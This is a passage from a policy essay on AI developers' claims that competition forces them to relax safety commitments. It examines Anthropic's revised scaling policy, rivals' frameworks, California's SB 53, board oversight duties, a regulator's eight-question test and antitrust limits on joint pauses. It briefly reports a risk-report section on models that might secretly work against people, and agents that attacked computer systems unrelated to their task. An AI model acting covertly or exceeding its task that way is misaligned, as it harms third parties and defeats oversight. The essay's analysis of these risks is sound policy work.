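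Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So by its own account, it gave up the promise because of a forecast. A company may do better to revise a promise calmly than in a crisis, but the 2024 exception already covered the situation Anthropic feared, and Anthropic could have kept the promise until a rival triggered the exception.

Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 suggests that it didn't wait because some of the higher safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help. If Anthropic had reached the threshold well ahead of everyone else, the 2024 exception would not have applied, and it might have had to stop for years. In that case the safeguard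 is missing because nobody can yet supply it, and competition explains only why Anthropic is unwilling to wait.

Anthropic also says its warnings had not produced a common rule because policymakers in Washington had come to care more about competitiveness and because the evidence of danger was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but stronger models were out before longer laboratory studies could finish. Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. It instead admitted that it was making a weaker promise, which was more honest.

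Anthropic's own experience up to then did little to support the forecast. It had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs". Within months of its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons. The result may well be different at higher safety levels, but nobody had tried them.

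### Three scenarios and a gap

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI that coincides with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
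|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
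| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The second promise is a conditional commitment, which a firm in a genuine dilemma should be willing to make. But none of the three promises requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with a careless rival, which is the situation it says it fears. Anthropic's own plans would still apply in that case, and it says it would strongly consider pausing anyway.

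The promises also lapse when the facts are unclear. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in. Two equally careful companies that can't see each other's work could both conclude that nothing obliges them to wait. In the Gloucester coal case, uncertainty about rivals counted against the company that wanted to go ahead, but here it counts in favor of going ahead.

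These definitions began to matter in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told American financial regulators it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. Whether the first promise now applies depends on how soon Anthropic expects to have a model that meets the threshold, and on what it knows about its rivals.

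Outsiders can check little of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97, and thought the public version understated the change. But METR could not share forecasts about future models because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic made these to remove information that could speed up other developers, so competition is also a reason for withholding the evidence.

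### Marginal risk

The policy also sets requirements for cases where Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what others already cause. If the total risk from the industry is high, Anthropic must describe how its safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what good its models do and what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses most of Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report.

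This makes the argument harder to use quietly, but it sets no limit on what the directors and trustees may approve. Such a limit would be useful because the more recklessly a company's rivals behave, the more it can relax its safeguards before its marginal risk looks large. Suppose relaxing a safeguard raises the company's own chance of causing a catastrophe by *d*, and its rivals have a combined chance *R* of causing one independently. The marginal risk, which is the increase in total risk, is then *d*(1 − *R*). If *d* is 3 percentage points and each of four rivals has a 4% chance, the total rises by about 2.5 points. If each rival has a 50% chance, it rises by only 0.2 points.

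The increases also add up. If five companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 4.9%. If each in turn relaxes a safeguard and its risk rises to 4%, the total reaches 18.5%, even though no single step adds as much as 3 percentage points.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have needed the argument from competition for every risk. In the part of its *Risk Report* (2026) on models that might secretly work against people, all eight main claims concern Anthropic's own models and precautions. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. If the eight claims are right, the report's conclusion about this risk holds whatever other companies do.

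### What other companies promise

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, but only if it meets four conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

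OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's current policy because a rival must already have acted, not just be forecast to act, and OpenAI must keep its standards above the rival's. OpenAI must also announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to see when it uses the clause. The weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

The requirement to stay ahead of the rival may also achieve little. Suppose two careful companies have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a careless one has safeguards rated 2. If both careful companies have OpenAI's clause, this requirement lets each of them fall to 3. The worst company would then set the standard for everyone, within a small margin, which is the same flaw that makes price-matching a poor model for safety. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and it is the hardest one to measure.

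Google DeepMind's approach is looser. It said in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protections described there may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, but it set no test for deciding. In its February 2025 framework, Meta defines danger by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that adds nothing to what people can already do with other tools may not count. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI instead set fixed numerical limits, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. A rival's conduct doesn't change whether a model passes that test, although xAI could still change the number.

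### Defenders and critics of the change

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, has defended version 3.0 by arguing that the old promises created bad incentives and that companies would not have kept them. The incentive problem is real, because a company that must stop if its model crosses a line has a strong reason to find that it hasn't. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that its latest model had not crossed the threshold for automating junior researchers' work, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Nine months later, with less at stake, it announced that it had met a more demanding threshold. This is some evidence that the weaker promise made it easier for the company to be candid.

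The same dates also support the critics. Anthropic dropped its promise when keeping it was about to require a sacrifice, which is mainly when people need a promise. If the company was never going to pause alone, admitting this was better than letting the public believe otherwise, but the admission came more than two years late.

Some people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause before the company changed its policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, so that those companies will copy the practices. This works only if recruits can trust that the practices will last. Someone who chose Anthropic because it had promised to pause has a fair complaint, even if the new policy is wiser.

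GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gave a mixed assessment. It found that Anthropic's firm commitments now start from a low baseline. It also argued that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation, since a company that says it can't be safe alone has accepted that safety requires rules that apply to every company.

### Words and conduct in 2026

Anthropic has since asked for one repeatedly. In June, Amodei proposed mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

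In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does little to slow the company down but would let others verify compliance with a later agreement.

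Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that other companies' leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, soon joined the call. If they meant it, the leading companies are not in deadlock, but agreeing with an essay does not commit them to anything. In November, OpenAI did follow Anthropic's first step by announcing agreements with four outside assessors.

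The White House Accord, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, did not go as far as Amodei's plan. As Gan observed, it sets no speed limit. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Amodei published more detailed proposals on 30 November. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, perhaps by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It would control the pace of frontier AI development more broadly, though he still opposes a general pause.

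This time Anthropic also slowed down on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company has delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, until at least January for its next model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work, and quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial".

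*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the six-week delay. A single day's share price can move for many reasons, and six weeks is short, but the rise is some evidence against the claim that restraint drives investors away. It also makes the delay a weaker sign of sincerity, because a company that only wanted to look careful would be happy to make an announcement that raised its share price.

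Critics had made a similar point in June, when Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the company had filed confidentially to go public days earlier, and that sceptics saw such warnings as business strategy.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked in September why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. In a genuine dilemma, the answer is that a company loses by slowing down alone. Amodei also says that some kinds of coordination need the government's support for legal reasons. But Sacks had a point that companies can take small steps without permission, as Anthropic did eleven weeks later.

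Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry extends beyond the right. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that by December the proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

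A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in the autumn gives the charge some substance. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it stronger than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others. He judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. A company can honestly prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, but a national rule that replaces stricter state laws could also leave it with fewer obligations, so supporting one is weak evidence of a genuine dilemma. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by that date. A better test will be whether the framework includes limits that would bind Anthropic itself.

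The harshest criticism came on 18 November, in a statement the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published on its website. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause, and reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

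### The five premises

The claim that rivals lack the safeguard was partly false for ASL-3, since some competitors had similar protections. It is probably true for the higher levels, but Anthropic lacks those safeguards too. Outsiders can read the companies' policies and try to misuse their released models, but they can't see how well a company guards its weights or what it does with unreleased models, which matter most if AI is speeding up AI research.

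*Keeping the commitment would seriously weaken the company's competitive position.* Anthropic found ASL-3 affordable, and its share price held up through a six-week delay. A pause of a year or more could do much more harm, because customers and researchers might leave for a company with better models. Only Anthropic has the sales and staffing records needed to estimate that harm, and it could show them to an auditor without publishing them.

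*The lost ground goes to someone more harmful.* *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company would achieve little because "it would change who the front-runner is". A new front-runner makes the world more dangerous only if it is less careful than the old one. The signatories of the November statement evidently doubt that Anthropic is careful enough. Embedded evaluators could eventually compare how careful the companies are, if they are allowed to publish their findings.

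Amodei's argument from competition relies most on China. He argues that stopping or pausing would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. If Chinese companies don't slow down, an American delay would lose the lead only if the delay were longer than the lead. A six-week delay would lose it only if China were less than six weeks behind. Amodei hopes that pacing would gain a year or two, and the danger of losing the lead is much more serious over that time. The danger would be smaller if Chinese companies depend on copying American advances, since they would then slow down as well. Outsiders can compare released models but not unreleased ones, which both sides keep secret.

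The argument about China also supports only some kinds of relaxation. It may be a reason not to pause, but it is not a reason to accept weaker security, because a rival that steals the weights gets the model without building it. A company worried about China should want the strictest protection against theft, even if no competitor has it.

The weakest of the argument's five premises is that no milder remedy would do, and outsiders can check it against published documents. Anthropic could have kept its 2024 exception or adopted OpenAI's rule that a rival must act first. It could also have replaced the open-ended pause with a fixed one, like the delay it has now chosen, followed by a public decision on whether to continue. For competition with China, Amodei favours export controls and talks on safety, neither of which requires American companies to relax their safety commitments.

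Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a promise to act alone, and the objection about careless rivals would apply fully to it. If Anthropic can make that promise, it could also promise to stop in less extreme cases.

The argument assumes that relaxing a commitment does not lead rivals to relax further. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging others to adopt similar ones, and its embedded evaluators may have had the same effect on OpenAI. Anthropic's example can presumably also lead rivals to loosen their safeguards, and Google DeepMind has said that its protections may depend on what others do. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has had this effect, because that would require knowing which safeguards rivals' managers considered and rejected after February 2026,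 and why.

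## A procedure for regulators, boards and researchers

Most of the evidence about a competitive-necessity argument is in companies' private files. A regulator can often demand it, and a company's directors can ask for it. Either could put the eight questions below to a firm that wants to relax a safeguard. Five come from the argument's premises, and three concern the firm's own conduct. Several are adapted from the legal tests for coal mines, carbon permits and price-matching.

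Comparing total harm takes the most work, so it comes after four questions that may make it unnecessary.

| Question | What to ask for | Who can supply it | Answer that ends the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do rivals lack the safeguard? | Test certificates, supply contracts, published policies, samples to test | Rivals (in confidence), their suppliers and insurers | They have it or something as good: refuse |
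| 2. Does keeping it alone cost real ground? | Sales by month, lost bids, surveys of departing customers, dated forecasts | The firm and its customers | The firm is holding its ground, or would lose as much under a common rule: refuse |
| 3. Would a milder remedy do? | Costings for a shorter test, a sample test, a subsidy or a delay | The firm's engineers and accountants, an outside laboratory | One would prevent most of the loss: use that instead |
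| 4. Does the firm back a common rule? | A draft it would accept, its letters to legislators, its trade association's position | The firm and the legislators | It rejects every version: stop treating competition as the reason |
| 5. Would relaxing lower total harm? | Accident records by brand, rivals' spare capacity | Insurers, fire services, rivals | Harm rises on any believable figures: refuse |
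| 6. Would rivals then relax further? | A history of earlier cuts and responses, rivals' plans | Rivals, former employees | Their likely response would cancel the benefit: refuse |
| 7. Does the firm want to relax further than the rival has? | Both firms' procedures, side by side | An independent engineer | It does: allow no more than the rival's level |
| 8. Will it commit now to restore the safeguard? | A signed condition with a trigger, an end date and a penalty | The firm's board | It won't: refuse |

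Only rivals likely to take the firm's customers matter. If Brock sells untested batteries only to rental fleets, that gives Arden no reason to stop testing the batteries it sells to households.

A forecast of lost sales is more believable if it predates the firm's decision to seek relief. It should also separate customers who would go to rivals from those who would leave anyway. Suppose Arden loses 20 of every 100 customers because of the three-week wait, and five of those 20 give up on electric bicycles. Those five would leave even if Brock tested too, so competition accounts for only 15. The forecast that Instagram would lose 1.5 million teenagers a year because of private accounts didn't make this distinction.

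If Arden rejects every common rule, it is probably really claiming that the test isn't worth its cost, and it may be right. The regulator should treat that claim as a request to change the rule for every manufacturer, and disregard Brock. If Arden says it supports a common rule, the regulator should give more weight to actions that would be hard to fake than to speeches.

Arden may not cut its safety standards below Brock's level, and even a cut to that level must pass the comparison of total harm. Otherwise, safety standards would have the same flaw as price-matching.

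The promise to restore the test needs a trigger that an outsider can observe. A promise to restore it "when market conditions allow" would let Arden wait indefinitely. It would be better to require Arden to resume the three-week test within 60 days of Brock starting one, and after a year regardless, unless Arden proves its case again.

### Calculating the harm

The earlier calculation for Arden's batteries also works with amounts of business instead of shares. Let *B* be the business a firm would keep with or without the safeguard, *q* the further amount it would lose by keeping the safeguard, and *s* the substitution rate. Each unit of business does harm *k* at the firm if it keeps the safeguard, *u* at the firm if it drops the safeguard, and *v* at the rival.

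Relaxing takes total harm from *Bk* + *sqv* to (*B* + *q*)*u*, a change of

*B*(*u* − *k*) + *qu* − *sqv*.

A positive answer means that relaxing the commitment does more harm than keeping it. The numbers in the next table are invented. In both columns, *k* is 1, *u* is 3, *v* is 4 and *s* is 0.9, so the rival is the most dangerous producer and takes nearly all the lost business.

| | Firm would lose a fifth of its business | Firm would lose nine-tenths |
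|---|---|---|
| Business kept either way (*B*) | 80 | 10 |
| Business lost by keeping the safeguard (*q*) | 20 | 90 |
| Extra harm from the business kept either way | +160 | +20 |
| Harm from the business the firm holds on to by relaxing | +60 | +270 |
| Harm the rival no longer does | −72 | −324 |
| Change in total harm | +148 | −34 |

With these rates of harm, relaxing the safeguard helps only if the firm would lose more than about 77% of its business by keeping it. A firm facing a loss that large should have little trouble documenting it.

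The two results aren't equally reliable. When the firm would lose a fifth of its business, relaxing the commitment does more harm than keeping it unless the rival's harm per unit is above about 12, three times the assumed figure, so a regulator could refuse on rough data. When the firm would lose nine-tenths, relaxing stops helping if the substitution rate is below about 81% or if the rival's harm per unit is below about 3.6, so the regulator needs good evidence on both figures before it agrees.

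The formula leaves out how rivals react. If the rival has another 100 units of business and responds by cutting its own precautions, its harm per unit has to rise by only 0.34 to cancel the benefit of 34.

The formula works poorly for rare catastrophes. Battery fires are common enough to count, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to use for estimating *k*, *u* or *v*. The harm also may not depend on sales. If a rival has already built a dangerous model, taking back some of its customers doesn't make the model less dangerous, so the amount subtracted for the rival shrinks towards zero. The firm would then need a different argument, for instance that whoever leads now will build the next, more dangerous model. Because a catastrophe can't be undone, there is also a reason to prefer the safeguard when the two totals are close.

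The formula also omits the firm's influence on future rules, which could favour either choice. A firm that keeps testing shows that testing is affordable, and it has a reason to demand the same of others, as American companies did after Congress banned foreign bribery. But a firm that has lost nine-tenths of its business may not have the staff to take part in hearings on new rules.

### Regulators

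The firm should have to prove its losses, the cost of milder remedies and which rules it would accept, because it knows these best. The regulator is better placed to find out what rivals do, because competition law limits what the firm can ask them. If the facts remain unclear after both have tried, the safeguard should stay. A regulator can reasonably do more of the work for a small firm that can't afford consultants.

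Any relief should end on a fixed date, and the firm should have to prove its case again to renew it. Otherwise the relief continues by default until the regulator finds the time and political support to restore the safeguard.

The regulator should also publish its answers to the eight questions, giving ranges in place of confidential figures. Brock will then see Arden's claim that Brock's batteries are untested, and will have good reason to correct it if it is false.

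California already requires some AI companies to publicly justify major changes to their safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic endorsed the law, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

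This helps with safety policies that companies could previously rewrite without a word, but the duty is thin:

- The law doesn't define a material modification, as DLA Piper (2025) points out, and it doesn't specify what a justification must contain. "Our competitors don't do this" might be enough.
- The 30 days allow a company to relax a safeguard first and explain later.
- Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about their own catastrophic risks, how they manage them, or whether they follow their frameworks. A false statement about a rival's safeguards might fall outside that ban.
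- The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe the duty. Only the attorney general can sue.

The ban on misleading statements does not cover a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This standard is close to the one for matching a rival's price. Companies can black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the published reasons with the unredacted ones.

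New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws for advanced AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The report calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Any of the three states could make its law more useful by requiring a company that cites competition as its reason for relaxing a safeguard to name the rival, the safeguard the rival lacks, and the conditions under which the company would restore its own.

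### Boards

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts expect directors to oversee the risks that matter most to the business. In 2015, a listeria outbreak killed three people and forced the ice cream maker Blue Bell to recall all its products and lay off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Shareholders sued the directors, and in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let their claims proceed. Blue Bell's managers had decided for themselves whether to tell the board about food safety. According to JD Supra, the court held that a board must make an effort to inform itself about an issue so critical to the business.

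Two years later Boeing's directors faced similar claims over the 737 MAX in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The court allowed two claims to go ahead. The D&O Diary (2021) summarises them as alleging that the directors had set up no system for overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash, and had ignored warning signs between that crash and the second one. JD Supra reports that the directors then agreed to a $237.5 million settlement. Shareholders had sued on Boeing's behalf, so the money was for the company, not the victims' families.

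Both rulings allowed the claims to continue without deciding whether the directors were liable. Such claims remain hard to win, and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes a description of them as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. The duty mainly requires directors to pay attention, so a board that studies good evidence and then drops a safeguard the law doesn't require has probably fulfilled it, even if the decision is bad for the public.

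Still, the duty gives Arden's directors a personal reason to ask the eight questions before they approve ending the fire test, and to record the answers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stresses that boards should document their oversight in records they can show to shareholders who demand them.

Directors have a harder time finding advisers with nothing to gain. Arden's sales director earns commission, and its chief executive's bonus depends on profit. The head of the laboratory, who would lose their job if the test ended, has the opposite interest. The directors may own shares themselves.

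A committee of directors with no management role and few shares could hire an outside engineer for a fixed fee, payable whatever the engineer concludes, and bar the engineer from further work for Arden for two years. It could have one team estimate the lost sales and another estimate the fires, without telling either what the chief executive wants. The head of the laboratory should be able to speak to the committee without the chief executive in the room. Someone should also write the best case for keeping the test, because managers who want to drop it are unlikely to make that case well.

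Directors also need to hear from staff who are afraid to speak. SB 53 requires large AI developers to let employees who work on safety report serious dangers anonymously. Developers must pass these reports to their directors at least once a quarter, but not to any director accused in a report. A battery company could adopt the same arrangement voluntarily.

### Researchers

Researchers can check how often firms' forecasts of competitive losses come true by comparing each forecast, made before the decision, with the firm's sales afterwards. This works only if the firm kept or adopted the safeguard anyway. Firms are more likely to do that when they expect the loss to be small, so the most alarming forecasts usually go untested. A regulator could help by requiring each firm that asks for relief to file a forecast, and by publishing it beside the result a year later. The regulator would then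 know how far to discount that firm's next forecast.

Comparing a firm with its rival can exaggerate the firm's loss, because the rival may gain the sales the firm loses. Suppose Arden and Brock each sell 100 batteries a week, and a new test causes Arden to lose ten of those sales to Brock. Arden's sales fall by 10% and Brock's rise by 10%. The difference between the two changes is 20 percentage points, twice Arden's actual loss.

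A better method is to compare cities where Arden has introduced the test with similar cities where it hasn't. If the test reduces Arden's sales by 8% in cities where Brock competes and by 3% where it doesn't, competition accounts for about five percentage points of the loss. Brock's sales would then help to estimate the substitution rate, which is the share of Arden's lost customers who switched to Brock.

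Natural experiments of this kind arise when a rule applies to some firms and not others, as British capital requirements did with banks. SB 53's revenue threshold creates another, but so few companies train models large enough for the law to cover that a comparison might rest on two or three companies. Comparing states will probably reveal little, because an AI company usually offers the same model in all of them.

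Lobbying records can help show whether a firm wanted the common rule it says it lacked, and those on California's SB 53 are a good place to start. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. The California Legislature's analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made confidential the companies' assessments of models they use internally.

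The list doesn't identify who asked for each change. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the amendments with letters, meeting records and campaign donations. The search would have to include trade associations, because a company can praise a bill in public while its association works against it. A company that asked for a lower penalty may still have supported the rest of the law.

### When the race moves too fast

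An AI company might object that answering eight questions would take months, and that its rivals would release two new models in that time. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for legislators. Acting early on a fast-moving technology can entrench bad rules, while waiting for evidence leaves people exposed to serious risks.

Some inquiries can be quick. The FDA reviewed Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in 21 days, half the six weeks that Anthropic has delayed its next model. But the FDA had published its criteria in advance and had experienced reviewers, and most AI regulators have neither. They could collect much of the evidence before anyone asks to relax a commitment. SB 53 is a small start, because it normally requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

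If the relaxation is easy to reverse, the regulator can also allow it for a few weeks while it investigates. Arden could ship untested batches for 30 days, keep a sample from each, and recall any batch whose sample later failed testing. An AI company can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so the safeguard on publishing them should stay until the inquiry is over, even if the company falls somewhat behind its competitors.

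A deadline for the regulator is reasonable, but it should run from the day the firm hands over its evidence. Otherwise, if relief were automatic when time ran out, the firm could get it by sending the evidence late.

### Talks between rivals and antitrust law

Companies also say they can't agree on safeguards with rivals because doing so might violate antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, takes this worry seriously. American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, including agreements to limit output. A joint promise to stop developing AI models could look like one.

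Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI companies could therefore lose in court even if they proved that a joint pause would reduce total harm.

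Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a lone pause achieves little. A formal agreement to pause together carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The features that make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties, are also good evidence of an agreement.

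Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI already face such a claim. In September 2026, subscribers to AI services sued them over an alleged agreement to slow down. The subscribers argue that the companies made the agreement largely in public, when Amodei published his essay on pacing AI and the other companies' leaders endorsed it the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Whatever the court decides, the case shows that even a published promise to act if rivals do may carry some legal risk.

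In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin its own work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a later, broader request for an exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had already given his personal opinion that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and antitrust exemptions (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

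The suspicion is reasonable, because industries have often used safety standards to shut out competitors. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. The government is updating its guidelines on collaboration between competitors for the first time since 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would create a narrower exemption for companies that work together against threats such as the theft of model weights.

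The eight questions mostly avoid the problem because each firm deals only with the regulator. Brock submits its test records and Arden its forecasts, and neither sees the other's. Arden's promise to resume testing becomes a condition of its relief, and the regulator decides when Brock has met the trigger. Companies can also lobby for a common rule, and even the subscribers who are suing don't object to that, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

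As Felstead notes, a law that set a common rule for companies would remove most of the difficulty, because companies aren't conspiring when they obey a statute. California may consider such a law soon. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports on a December proposal for AI "speed limits".

Until such a law exists, companies with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for an opinion on it. Just Security warns that an answer often takes months, which is too slow in an emergency but not for a company that has worried about a race for years. If a company says antitrust law stops it from agreeing on a safeguard with its rivals, a regulator should ask to see its request for an opinion and the date on it.
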